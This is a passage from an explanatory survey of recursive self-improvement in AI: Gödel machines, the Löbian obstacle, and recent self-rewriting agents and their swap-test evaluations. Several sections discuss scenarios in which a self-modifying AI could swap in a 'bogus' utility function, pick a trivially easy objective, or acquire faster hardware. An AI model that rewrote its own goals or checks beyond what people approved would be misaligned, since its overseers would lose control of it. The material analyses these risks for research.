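These scores make some gains look larger than they are. On one image task, the original recipe's results hardly varied, so cutting error by about 5 percent counted as 20 standard deviations. Even so, every model gained on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the evolved knowledge helped the two GPT models. It slightly lowered the average for Opus 5.5, the model that had produced it, although Opus did better on four of the six tasks.

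The knowledge probably became too specific. Opus's score on the new image-and-text tasks rose from 8.71 to 9.75 after the first generation, which had added general advice such as lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of training. The score then fell as the playbook filled with recipes for the three familiar tasks. One of the library's update programs, run without an agent to adapt it, cut an image classifier's accuracy from 56 to 35 percent.

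On familiar tasks, the evolved agent also made most of its gains with its first change to the optimizer. When Lu and colleagues froze the optimizer after that change, the agent scored 14.56, no worse than when it made all 20 decisions. On the new image and text tasks, later decisions raised the score from 6.82 to 8.23. Continuing to revise the learning rule therefore seems to matter mainly where the agent has no good recipe to begin with.

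RSI-Opt changes more of the learning process than OPAL does, but Lu and colleagues kept the task's architecture, data, loss and number of updates fixed. They also fixed the language model's weights, the scoring rule and the meta-agent's instructions. They describe the result as recursive improvement of the agent's knowledge that leaves the meta-agent's method of improving that knowledge unchanged.

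### Changing the architecture during training

The company doubleAI let an agent change most of what Lu and colleagues had held fixed. Its *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) reports that the agent can change a network's data, objective, update rule and architecture during training.

The agent first looks for what the network is failing to learn. One tool for this, which doubleAI says the agent invented, is the "phantom gradient", a measure of what the network still needs. The agent then writes several small programs that might provide it, ranks them, and inserts the best one into the network as a new layer, which the company calls a code layer. Gradient descent can keep training the rest of the network, including how much it relies on each code layer. One code layer calculates gradients of the network's hidden states while the network processes its input, and uses them to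 correct errors.

The reasoning behind code layers is that gradient descent makes small, continuous changes and often produces shortcuts, while a program applies the same rule to every input. doubleAI trained a network on CLRS-Text, a set of classical algorithm problems such as sorting. The network handled problems of the sizes it had seen in training but not the sizes in between, even after twice as much training. Code layers raised accuracy on the in-between sizes from 33 to 79 percent. However, the task suits the method unusually well. A coding agent already knows many classical algorithms, so some of the gain may come from the agent writing its own knowledge into the network. It is harder to say what a code layer should compute for tasks that nobody can write as a short program.

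In another experiment, adding layers during training gave different results from including the same layers at the start, and the company concludes that timing matters. This is evidence that changing the architecture mid-run has effects that choosing it beforehand does not.

doubleAI supplied the goals and the benchmarks. The company expects future models to retrain and redesign themselves, "with people setting only the goal and the rules". A network that could choose its own objective without such limits might pick one that is trivially easy to satisfy.

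In most of this work the agent and the network are different systems, but in one experiment DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese open model, was both. With a code layer that reads its hidden states, its accuracy on problems from two 2026 mathematics contests, AIME and HMMT, rose from 64 to 71 percent. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a seven-point gain there would be about two problems. The model changed its own architecture, which neither SEAL's model nor the November weight editors could do, but a higher contest score does not show that the altered model would design better layers than the original.

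## The Gödel machine: rewriting any part of itself after a proof

The systems that changed their own learning rule or architecture all ran inside software they could not change, such as a scoring rule or a script that selected networks. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program with no such protected software. It may rewrite any of its own code, including the code that searches for rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves.

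### How the machine works

The machine is a computer that runs for T steps. At every step, a fixed transition function F computes its whole memory state s from the previous state and the state of its surroundings, Env:

s(t) = F(s(t − 1), Env(t − 1))

Part of the machine's memory holds its software. Other parts hold a clock, inputs from outside and the machine's outputs.

The initial software has two components. A problem solver, which can be any existing learning algorithm, acts on the surroundings and collects rewards. A proof searcher runs alongside it and looks for useful rewrites. The designer also supplies a goal in the form of a utility function. Schmidhuber's standard example is

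u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here r is the reward at each step, and E_μ is the average over the ways the surroundings might behave, given what the designer knows about them. The utility is therefore the machine's expected total reward from now until the end of its life. Every step spent searching or switching uses up some of that life, so the formula automatically accounts for the time spent.

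To prove anything about its future, the machine needs axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. The axioms describe how each hardware instruction changes the memory, which inputs count as reward, what the designer knows about the surroundings, and the utility function. Under one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, the total reward increases by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. The axioms also describe the initial software in full. The software can contain this description without circularity, just as a quine, a program that prints its own source code, can.

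The proof searcher runs many small programs that Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. A technique builds a proof line by line with a few instructions. One instruction adds an axiom, another applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines, and another records the current contents of some memory cells as an observed fact. Since no instruction can add an arbitrary line, no technique can write an invalid proof. A technique can also store a candidate rewrite, called switchprog, in a reserved area of memory.

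The machine runs switchprog only if a proof ends in the target theorem:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

The time t₁ lies slightly in the future, so the machine has time to finish the check. If the bit is 1, the machine hands control to switchprog, and if it is 0, the machine keeps its current software and goes on searching. The theorem therefore means that switching at t₁ is worth more than continuing to search. Once it proves the theorem, the machine sets the bit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and starts switchprog, which may overwrite the solver, the searcher or both.

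### Weighing a faster routine

Suppose a machine has 900,000 steps left and earns one unit of reward for each task it finishes. Its current routine takes 10 steps per task, including the time spent searching for proofs. A proof technique finds a routine that takes 5 steps per task, but installing it would take 1,000 steps, during which the machine earns nothing.

If no further change were possible, the choice would be easy. The old routine would earn 90,000 and the new one 899,000 / 5 = 179,800. But the search might later turn up a routine that takes only 4 steps. Suppose it would do so after D more steps, and that installing this routine would also take 1,000 steps. A machine that waits for it earns

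D/10 + (899,000 − D)/4

If the 5-step software has no proof searcher, switching now earns 179,800 whatever D is, so waiting is better if D is less than about 300,000. The 5-step routine is a big improvement, but installing it without a proof searcher could prevent the machine from switching to a better one later.

If the 5-step software keeps the searcher, the machine can still find the 4-step routine, but 1,000 steps later than it would have done. It then earns

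D/5 + (898,000 − D)/4

Switching now earns D/10 − 250 more than waiting, so it is better if D is more than 2,500. To prove the target theorem, the machine would have to show that it would not find a better routine within 2,500 steps. It might do so by showing that the techniques scheduled for those steps are too short to produce one.

The machine only needs to prove which utility is larger, not compute either one exactly. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. If the machine will run for a long time, it may be easy to prove that the rewrite will save more time than it takes, without calculating the exact gain. He also expects limited rewrites to be easier to justify than total ones. A hungry agent at 8 p.m. with an empty fridge can prove that it should leave for a supermarket that closes at 8:30 without first working out the best route.

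### What "globally optimal" means

Schmidhuber's main theorem is that any rewrite made after proving the target theorem is globally optimal if the axioms are consistent. By "globally optimal" he means that starting the rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

A simple search that accepts every improvement can get stuck, because a change that helps now may block a better one later. The Gödel machine's target theorem instead compares switching now with not switching, and the value of not switching already includes any later rewrite the searcher would find. If waiting for a later rewrite were worth more, the theorem would be false, and the machine could not prove it from true axioms.

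The same reasoning avoids the regress of rules for improving rules. A rewrite of the proof searcher must pass the same test as a rewrite of the solver, and that test accounts for the rewrite's effects on all later ones. Schmidhuber describes this as collapsing all the "meta-levels" into one.

"Globally optimal" here means only that a rewrite is at least as good as what this particular searcher would find in the time left, so a far better program may exist that the searcher would never reach. The guarantee also depends on the axioms. If they imply that all future tasks will involve sorting lists, the machine can prove that deleting its other routines saves time. If arithmetic problems arrive a week later, the rewrite turns out to be disastrous, even though it was optimal according to the axioms. The theorem requires the axioms to be consistent, but consistent axioms can still be wrong about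 which tasks will come.

### What stays fixed

Schmidhuber lists several parts that a rewrite can change, including some that a designer might expect to be permanent.

| Part | Can a rewrite change it? |
|---|---|
| Problem solver | Yes |
| Proof searcher | Yes, and a rewrite can delete it |
| Axioms | Yes, for example by adding theorems that follow from the old axioms |
| Utility function and target theorem | Yes, if the new ones are provably better according to the old ones |
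| Clock and input cells | No, the hardware reserves them |
| Transition function | No |

Even the hardware does not completely limit the machine, because the machine can act on its surroundings. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a 100-year life that proves it would gain by spending ten years building faster hardware.

But the conditions for changing the axioms and the goal are strict. Adding theorems that already follow from the axioms can shorten later proofs but cannot make any new conclusion provable. Schmidhuber also answers the worry that a machine might adopt a "bogus" utility function under which its rewards would be huge. The machine could make that change only after proving it useful under its present utility function, and switching functions does not by itself earn more reward under the present one.

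The designer's original choices therefore keep their influence even after the machine has overwritten them. The machine uses its initial axioms and utility function to evaluate the first rewrite. If that rewrite replaces them, the machine uses the new versions to evaluate the next one, but it adopted those versions only because they passed evaluation under the old ones. Of the systems described so far, the Gödel machine comes closest to full control, since every line of its software is open to change, but a person still decided what counts as an improvement.

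### Undoing changes that do not pay

Schmidhuber had built self-modifying programs in the 1990s that relied on experience instead of proof. *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (Schmidhuber, 1994) describes a system that picks each instruction at random, using a table of probabilities. Most instructions do arithmetic or act on the surroundings, but two of them raise or lower entries in the table. The table also governs how often those two instructions run, so the system can change how it changes itself.

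A rule that the system cannot modify sits above the table. Before each change, the software saves the old probabilities, the time and the total reward so far. It later restores the old probabilities if the change has not paid off. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, state the condition for keeping changes as follows:

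R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …

R(t) is the total reward up to the present time t, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the times of the surviving changes, oldest first. The system must have earned reward faster since the oldest change than over its whole life, and faster still since each later change. If the newest change fails this test, the success-story algorithm undoes it and tests the one before.

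Suppose a system has earned 40 units of reward by step 400, when it makes change A. It has earned 130 by step 700, when it makes change B, and 190 by step 1,000, when the algorithm runs. Reward per step is 0.19 over the system's whole life, 0.25 since A and 0.20 since B. The algorithm undoes B because reward has come more slowly since B than since A, even though it has come faster than the lifetime average. It then keeps A because reward since A has also come faster than the lifetime average.

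This calculation includes the time spent on learning and checking. It also credits A with rewards from later changes, which favours early changes that lead to good ones. Because some changes take time to bring rewards, the system can learn to delay the check.

In one implementation, Schmidhuber and colleagues combined the algorithm with a program search that raised the probabilities of instructions found in successful programs. Search time fell sharply over a sequence of increasingly complex environments that the learner could only partly observe.

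The weakness is that the system has only one history to learn from. If the tasks had become harder at step 700 for reasons unrelated to B, the algorithm would still have undone B, and if they had become easier, it might have kept a useless change. Schmidhuber acknowledged this in 1994, writing that the system never has proof that a change caused the extra reward. Restoring the old probabilities also does not undo the system's effects on the outside world. Schmidhuber (2020) recalls in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn* that the lack of any guarantee that the changes were optimal led him to the Gödel machine.

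### Proof, reward history and test scores

Current systems mostly accept changes based on test scores, as SELFWRITE does with its weight edits. Fitness monotonic execution uses past reward, but unlike the success-story algorithm, it never undoes a change.

For example, suppose a program could cut its running time by a tenth by switching off the routine that learns new kinds of task. A test made up of today's tasks would favour the change, because the program would run faster and the test would include nothing new. The success-story algorithm would keep the change at first, then undo it if new tasks arrived and the rate of reward fell enough. A Gödel machine would have to decide in advance. If its axioms ruled out new kinds of task, it would switch the routine off and might never get it back. If they implied that new tasks were likely, it could not prove the change worthwhile and would keep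 the routine.

| | Proof | Reward history | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the decision comes | Before the change | After it, repeatedly | After a trial, usually once |
| What it takes into account | All effects until the end of life, as far as the axioms describe them | Everything since the change | Results on the test problems |
| Main source of error | Wrong or incomplete axioms | Outside events that look like effects of the change | Chance, and effects that the test does not measure |
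| Cost | Potentially enormous | Part of the system's life | The price of running the test |

### Useful changes that the machine cannot prove

Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Some helpful rewrites may therefore be unprovable, and Schmidhuber accepts that the machine has to ignore them. He also accepts that one can construct environments in which the machine never proves a target theorem. He replies that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either".

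Engineers often adopt changes because they did well in a trial, without being able to prove them useful. A Gödel machine can also use trials. Its utility is an average over possible outcomes, so it can prove that an experiment is worth trying even though the experiment may fail. It can also record the results as observed facts and use them in a proof. It could therefore adopt a rewrite because the rewrite did well in 2,000 trials, as long as its axioms describe how those trials relate to future tasks.

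Such an axiom would have to imply that future problems resemble the test problems. Developers who rely on test scores make the same assumption without writing it down. Requiring a proof would not remove the uncertainty, but the designer would have to state the assumption, and the machine would depend on it being true.

### The cost of searching for proofs

The initial searcher tries proof techniques in phases. In phase i, it runs every technique w whose probability P(w) is at least 2⁻ⁱ, for up to 2ⁱP(w) steps. The total time is at most a constant multiple, roughly 1/P(w), of the time the fastest technique w needs.

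That constant can be extremely large. If there are 50 possible instructions, all equally likely, a particular 20-instruction technique has a probability of 1 in 50²⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁴. A computer that ran a billion billion steps per second would need at least 300 million years to reach it.

Schmidhuber replies that the searcher can speed itself up once it proves, with little computation, that a faster version is worthwhile. A designer can also give the machine useful theorems at the start, and Schmidhuber ends the paper by asking which ones to choose. He adds that people also struggle with hard proofs.

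Automated proof has since improved greatly. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that progress in verification and language models is a reason to reconsider self-modifying programs whose changes must come with proofs. A language model could propose both the rewrite and its proof, and a much simpler program could check the proof, so it would be safe to use an unreliable model.

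Even with better provers, someone would still have to specify what the machine should prove. For a chatbot, the axioms would have to describe what people will ask, and the utility function would have to define a good answer. Nobody has written either in a form that a proof checker could use. Requiring a proof before accepting a change is more realistic for narrow claims, such as that a faster routine always returns the same result as the old one.

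### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Another objection concerns how a machine reasons about its own later versions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in 2013, and *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) applied it to the Gödel machine.

Suppose a machine uses a formal theory T, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference, and considers switching to a successor that also acts only on what T proves. To approve the switch, the machine has to show that the successor's later choices will be good. The obvious argument is that the successor will choose only what T proves to be good, and that whatever T proves is true. Writing □φ for "T proves φ", the machine would need T to prove

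□φ → φ

for every relevant statement φ. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that T can prove this formula only when it can already prove φ itself. If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, the formula amounts to a claim that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

The machine therefore cannot use the obvious argument to approve even a copy of itself with one harmless improvement, a problem called the Löbian obstacle. Adding the missing formula as an axiom does not help, because T would then prove its own consistency and therefore be inconsistent.

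Fallenstein and Soares also give an informal example of what goes wrong when an agent relies too much on its later reasoning. The agent's goal is that somebody presses a button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and doing nothing leaves it in the same situation. It argues that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will be pressed later, so waiting seems fine. The same argument works at every step, so the agent never presses the button, which they call the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses a standard theory cannot complete the argument, so it presses the button.

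One partial solution uses a sequence of theories. T₀ is a standard theory, and each later theory adds the assumption that whatever the previous one proves is true. A machine that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the machine reaches T₀ and can no longer justify changes in this way.

Another solution uses an infinite sequence of theories, each of which can prove that the next is trustworthy, so the rewrites never run out. It works only for statements that a computer could check step by step, such as the claim that, for every step ℓ, an AI has not destroyed the world by then. Fallenstein and Soares showed how to put a goal of maximising total reward into this form if later rewards count for less. They still regarded the general problem as open. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced another paper by them on how an agent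 can reason reliably about its future versions.

The difficulty affects both sides of the Gödel machine's target theorem, because the machine can neither show that a successor with the same axioms will make good rewrites nor set a limit on what its present software might achieve. If its axioms were inconsistent, the present software could "prove" anything, and might by luck adopt the best possible program. Since the machine cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that switching is better. The 5-step routine example avoided this problem by assuming that both versions would later find the same 4-step routine.

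Schmidhuber argued that later rewrites cannot undo the benefit of the first, because the machine makes the first rewrite only after proving it useful in light of all later ones. This explains why the machine does not make bad rewrites, but Fallenstein and Soares object that it may also fail to make good ones.

The objection is weaker when the reward has a known maximum. Schmidhuber describes an environment where repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward, while the initial solver is still in a long preparation phase that earns nothing. Starting to press later would lose reward, so the machine can approve a switch to pressing the lever now without assuming anything about its future proofs. A finite lifetime also helps because it limits the length of the proofs the machine can write. Gödel's theorem does not prevent the machine from proving that no contradiction occurs in proofs up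 to that length. The lecture notes *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* include such bounded proofs among the proposed solutions, but describe them as failing at deep reasoning.

Replacing proofs with probabilities does not automatically solve the problem. According to Fallenstein and Soares, an earlier system built on probabilities ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. Testing avoids the obstacle because a fixed outside test measures how the successor performs without requiring a theory of its reasoning. In a reply to *seeking collaborators*, a 2024 call for research on this problem, one commenter suggests accepting a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm, while leaving it general enough for the AI beneath it to become very powerful. The commenter thinks this might make desirable properties easier to prove.

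### Attempts to build one

The Gödel machine has remained mostly a theoretical design. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber proposed ways to build one in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011), but in MIRI's *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), Steunebrink still described an actual implementation as ongoing work. He explained that programmers once wrote self-modifying code to save expensive memory and largely gave it up because it caused errors. He saw a new opportunity in letting the machine reason about when and how to modify its code.

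Later systems have adopted the Gödel machine's name more often than its use of proofs. Zhang and colleagues showed that their theoretical self-improving program is equivalent in a defined sense to a Gödel machine and shares its optimality guarantee. They also found that practical systems have replaced proof with statistical estimates or benchmark results. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which changes its own code, relies on outside benchmarks. *Gödel Agent*, by Yin, Wang and colleagues, describes an agent that rewrites itself, inspired by the 2003 design.

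## Whether the improved system is a better improver

Systems named after the Gödel machine mostly use a benchmark in place of the proof the original requires, and keep a rewrite if the new version scores better. The score measures how well a system does the benchmark's tasks, but recursive self-improvement depends on how well the system can produce its own successor, which is a different ability.

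### Two improvers, one starting point

Suppose a coding system solves 40 of 100 problems that its developers exclude from the improvement process. Its improver rewrites the system's prompts and tools, and the score rises to 60. The improver also rewrites its own instructions. In the next round, the new improver raises the score to 68.

A fixed improver could also have produced two rounds of gains, so the rising score does not show that the improver got better. The smaller second gain does not show that it got worse either, since the first round may have solved the easiest problems. To find out, the developers can have the old improver work on a copy of the system that scored 60, with the same budget, and test the result on the same 100 problems. Suppose it scores 65.

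| Starting system | Gain from old improver | Gain from new improver |
|---|---|---|
| Original, scoring 40 | 20 | Not tried |
| After one round, scoring 60 | 5 | 8 |

The 20 and the 8 come from the original run, and the 5 comes from the extra experiment. From the same start, the new improver gains 8 points and the old one gains 5, so rewriting the improver helped. If the old improver had gained 12, the rewrite would have made the improver worse, even though the system's score kept rising.

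An experiment of this kind is a swap test. Chen and colleagues, who examined how studies of recursive self-improvement support their claims, write the condition for a better improver as

g(s, I_new) > g(s, I_old)

where g(s, I) is the average gain when improver I works on system s with a fixed budget. The test tasks must have played no part in choosing the changes. An ordinary run never tries two improvers on the same system. Chen and colleagues prove that if the state of the system fully determines its improver, further runs of the same kind cannot separate the effect of one from the effect of the other.

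Two systems with the same score can differ in how easy they are to improve. In their example, systems A and B both score zero, but any improver raises A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. This could happen if a single bug blocks every answer in B, while A lacks the knowledge it needs. If an old improver were tested on A and a new one on B, the new one would appear better by 0.7, although the two are equally good.

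Luck can also affect the result. Suppose the developers of the coding system repeat the swap test four times, and the new improver gains 6, 11, 8 and 7 points while the old one gains 4, 7, 5 and 4. The averages are still 8 and 5, but the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −0.3 to 6.3, so the two improvers might be equally good. More runs would narrow the interval, but each one repeats a full round of improvement, which can take days.

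Another control is to run the entire loop twice, once with an improver that may change and once with a frozen copy of the original. This fixed-improver control shows whether letting the improver change gives better results over a run. But the two runs soon work on different systems, and a lucky early change can leave one of them with a system that is easier to improve. Its final lead is then weak evidence that its improver is better.

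Developers also have to decide what belongs to the improver. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* proposes comparisons for robots that treat the update code and the improver's memory as part of the improver, and start the robots with identical skills. This division is harder for a model that writes its own training data, because the same weights generate the data and are trained on it. When SEAL's outer loop changes the writer, it therefore changes the student too. A swap test would need the old and new writers to produce data for identical copies of one student.

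### Rewriting the code around a fixed model

The test is easier to run when the improver is a separate program. In STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer, the improver is a short piece of code that takes another program and a function for scoring it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. STOP can also run the improver on its own source code, scoring each new version by how well it improves other programs. The language model wrote improvers that used known search methods, including genetic algorithms.

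STOP therefore selects directly for skill at improving. Its developers compared the original and self-improved versions on the same tasks, starting from the same solutions. According to Chen and colleagues, the self-improved version did better with GPT-4, but not with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. A more elaborate search helps only if the model can supply good candidates.

STOP's developers do not call it full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes. But STOP qualifies as self-modification by the improver standard, since each version it keeps changes how it searches for the next. The developers' reservation is closer to the standard of full control, because the model writes every proposal and nothing in the loop can improve the model's ability to program.

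In Gödel Agent, the same program solves tasks and improves itself. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how the agent reads its current code, measures its performance, patches the code while it is running, and then calls its decision routine again. It may have just rewritten that routine. In its developers' comparison, Gödel Agent did better than Meta Agent Search, another method for designing agents, which ran at a different cost. Such a comparison cannot show whether Gödel Agent's later versions were better at rewriting themselves than its earlier ones.

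The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents instead of a single current version. In each round it selects some agents from the archive as parents, and each parent edits its own code to produce a new agent. Every agent in the archive has some chance of being selected, so a version that scores poorly can still have successful descendants. The agents cannot edit the rule for choosing parents.

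*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) argues that an agent that codes better should also be better at improving itself, because changing its own code is a coding task. This is plausible, but work on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system of the same kind, found that an agent's own benchmark score can diverge from how well its descendants perform. That system therefore uses the performance of an agent's descendants to decide which agent to modify next.

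"Darwin Gödel Machine" also reports a control in which the original agent made every change. The version with evolving improvers did better, so letting the improver change helped over the run. But the two archives had different contents after the first few rounds, so the control cannot show how an early and a late agent would compare if both edited the same code.

Outside coding, skill at the task is also a weaker proxy for skill at self-improvement. An agent that gets better at reviewing scientific papers has no obvious reason to get better at rewriting its own program. *Hyperagents* (2026) addresses this by putting two agents into one editable program. One does the task, and the other, the meta agent, proposes changes. The meta agent can rewrite any part of the program, including itself, so the procedure for making changes can be modified too.

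In a transfer test, hyperagents that had evolved on some kinds of task produced better agents on a new kind of task than the starting version did. Chen and colleagues point out that the task agent moved to the new domain together with the meta agent, so the evolved and original versions began from different systems, as in the example with A and B. The advantage may have come partly from the better starting point, which weakens the evidence that the meta agent had learned something general about making improvements. A swap test would have paired the evolved meta agent with the original task agent.

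### The ignition test

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, ran a swap test on AIDE², a system meant to improve the code of a research agent. The research agent takes an existing program and tries to raise its score on some measure. An outer agent proposes a rewrite of the research agent. The software then tests the rewritten agent on a set of AI research tasks, at a fixed cost per task, and keeps it if its average score on hidden data beats the best so far.

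Over eight days the outer agent made 99 proposals, of which AIDE² accepted seven, and the average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. In two further runs, AIDE² accepted two and four changes. The number of accepted changes is weak evidence of progress by itself. Chen and colleagues calculate that if all 99 proposals were useless and their scores differed only by independent random error, the best score so far would still increase on about four occasions.

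Tests outside the loop are much better evidence that the research agent improved. On four benchmarks not used for selection, the final agent matched or beat one that human engineers had developed over two years. One benchmark involved improving the forecasts of a physics-based weather model, a kind of problem that the selection tasks did not include.

The human-built agent wrote all 99 proposals for changing the evolving agent, which had not yet acted as an improver itself. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call the ignition test, in which two outer agents tried to improve AIDE₄₇, the best agent from the first half of the run. One was AIDE₄₇ itself and the other was the human-built agent. Each made three independent runs of 50 steps.

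The average final scores were 0.780 for AIDE₄₇ and 0.782 for the human-built agent. AIDE₄₇ got close to its final score in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent. But the three runs on each side varied widely, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and write that more runs would cost too much. The scores also come from the tasks that the loop used for selection, and Srikanth and colleagues did not repeat the outside benchmarks for the agents that the ignition test produced.

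Even a clear result would have answered only a narrow question, because the test compared AIDE₄₇ with the human-built agent, a demanding baseline, and not with the simpler agent from which the evolution began. AIDE₄₇ might be a much better improver than its ancestor and still only match the human-built agent. The ignition test shows no obvious loss of ability when the evolved agent takes over the outer loop.

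### When the recipe or the weights change

In STOP and AIDE², the language model stays the same. MetaRSI also changes the model's training data and weights. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe three operators in *MetaRSI / RSI2*. One turns the model's own attempts into checked training examples, another edits its prompts, memory and tools, and the third fine-tunes the model with LoRA. A scheduler decides which operator to use next and can revise how each operator makes its proposals. After a full run, another agent reads the record and rewrites the scheduler's rules. A single open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plays all these roles, so it writes its own training data.

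After the first run, Tan and colleagues made two copies of the improved system. They let the original improver work on one copy and the updated improver on the other, with the same budget and hidden tests. The average gain over four benchmarks was 4.9 points for the original improver and 7.2 for the updated one.

| Benchmark | Number of tasks | Extra gain from the updated improver (points) |
|---|---|---|
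| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 89 | 1.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repairs) | 731 | 1.7 |
| GPQA, hard subset (science questions) | 100 | 2.6 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 60 | 3.3 |

Each figure is an average over five runs. The differences point the same way on all four benchmarks, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but each one is small. The advantage is two problems on AIME and one or two tasks on Terminal-Bench. The agent that rewrote the scheduler's rules had also just watched a run aimed at these same kinds of task, so its revised rules may suit those tasks in particular. This happened with RSI-Opt, whose evolved playbook helped far less on unseen tasks.

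The same model played every role for both copies, so the extra gain came from the revised rules. That gain is not evidence that training on its own data had made the model better at writing data. To test that, Tan and colleagues would have had to keep the rules fixed and swap the weights of the model that applied them.

They continued both branches to five runs, for a total gain of 26.2 points with continual updates to the improver and 20.7 without. From the third run on, the two improvers worked on different systems, so these totals come from a comparison with a fixed improver. Between the second run and the fifth, the gain per run fell from 7.2 points to 1.4 with the updates and from 4.9 to 0.7 without them. Updating the improver slowed the decline but did not make the gains grow.

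SpecRSI changes the weights of the improver itself. *Drafting Agents, Not Just Tokens* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a way to improve an agent's prompts, tools and workflows when testing is expensive. The improver's three trained parts are a language model with a LoRA add-on that drafts edits, a small network that estimates how much a line of work is likely to gain, and another that chooses whether to draft more versions or test existing ones. The improver may build on a draft before it finishes testing it, but it adopts only versions that have passed all their tests.

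To train the improver, the software runs three complete searches from the same starting agent. It then makes the choices from the more successful searches more likely, much as SEAL reinforces self-edits that raised a score. Because the improver and the agent are separate, Xu and colleagues could run the swap test cleanly. The improver raised the same starting agent's score by 5.7 points before this training and by 6.9 after it. The average difference over five paired runs was 1.20 points (95 percent interval 1.11 to 1.29).

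That interval is narrow, but it covers only variation among five runs of one experiment. The gains were also measured on the tests that guided the search, not on separate problems. An improver trained on those results may have become better at finding agents that do well on the tests, which is not quite the same as finding better agents. Xu and colleagues do report held-out results for the system as a whole, such as a success rate on software problems 6 percentage points above the Huxley-Gödel Machine's, but these compare different methods and do not isolate the effect of training the improver.

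In a separate 20-round comparison, the agent gained 42.1 points in total when the improver's training continued after every round and 21.2 when the improver stayed frozen. Together with the swap test, this makes it likely that the training helped. A fixed reinforcement rule trained the improver in both experiments, so SpecRSI's improver learned to improve agents but not to improve itself.

### What happens after a second update

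A model that trains on its own text should be the most direct case, since the model being updated also writes the next round of training data. If an update made it better at writing that data, one would hope later updates would preserve earlier gains. In *Third Eye*, Dutta, Padala and colleagues (2026) followed five small models, with three to eight billion weights each, through two such updates.

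Dutta and colleagues had a model attempt a set of training problems in mathematics or programming. The model got up to eight tries at correcting each one it failed, and a program kept only the corrections that reached the right answer or passed the code tests. The model trained on two of these corrections for 50 steps. The updated model then wrote a new set of corrections and trained on two of those. Each time, the researchers measured the change in accuracy, with equal weight on the trained kind of problem, a different set of problems in the same field, and general knowledge.

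| Model | After one update (points) | After two updates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −0.25 | −0.36 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.28 | −3.16 |
| SmolLM3-3B | −3.41 | −7.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.44 | −1.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.42 | −5.92 |

The figures are changes from the original model for the candidates that did best on a separate set of problems after the first update. For the two smallest Qwen and Llama models together, the second update lowered scores by 1.78 points, with an interval from 0.68 to 2.88. SmolLM3 and the larger Llama model also scored lower, and chance is unlikely to explain their losses. Qwen3-8B's loss was small enough that chance might explain it. Most of the losses were in mathematics and programming, the skills the training was supposed to improve.

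These results do not show that self-written data in general makes models worse. Training for 50 steps on only two examples shows the model each one hundreds of times, which can make it specialise too narrowly. Reducing the steps to 25 or 10 made no clear difference, but Dutta and colleagues did not test larger batches. SEAL, which trained on many more documents, improved its model's scores.

They also tried to find out whether the student or the writer was at fault, by training copies of both the original model and the once-updated model on corrections from each. The student's starting weights made no clear difference, with intervals extending about two points or more on either side of zero. The design also varied the writer, but the two sets of corrections came from different computing setups, so differences between the writers would be hard to interpret. Whether one round of training made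 the models better or worse at writing their next round of training data remains open.

Dutta and colleagues also tested the effect of self-written data more directly, by replacing each model's own verified solution with the dataset's reference solution to the same problem. Both kinds of solution were correct, but the models trained on reference solutions scored 11.56 points lower, with an interval from 8.64 to 14.45.

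Dutta and colleagues warn against concluding from this that a model learns better from its own words than from somebody else's, because the two kinds of text differed in more than authorship. The reference solutions were only 41 to 61 percent as long as the model's own text, so the model had fewer tokens to learn from in the same number of steps. After training on the reference solutions, the models also gave shorter answers and wrote more code with syntax errors. In the smaller Llama model, the share of programs that would not parse rose from 1.66 to 18.55 percent.

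Another likely factor is that a model already assigns fairly high probability to its own solutions, so training on them changes the weights less. If so, self-written data did better here because it did less harm, since training on it had not clearly improved these models. A fairer test would use reference solutions rewritten to match the length and detail of the model's own, or solutions from another model of similar ability.

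### How often researchers run the test

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues collected papers whose titles or abstracts use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. They found 114 studies that built and evaluated such a loop. Of these, 90 call their own system recursive self-improvement, and 26 of the 90 claim that the improver itself got better. The table shows the kind of comparison each of the 26 uses to support that claim.

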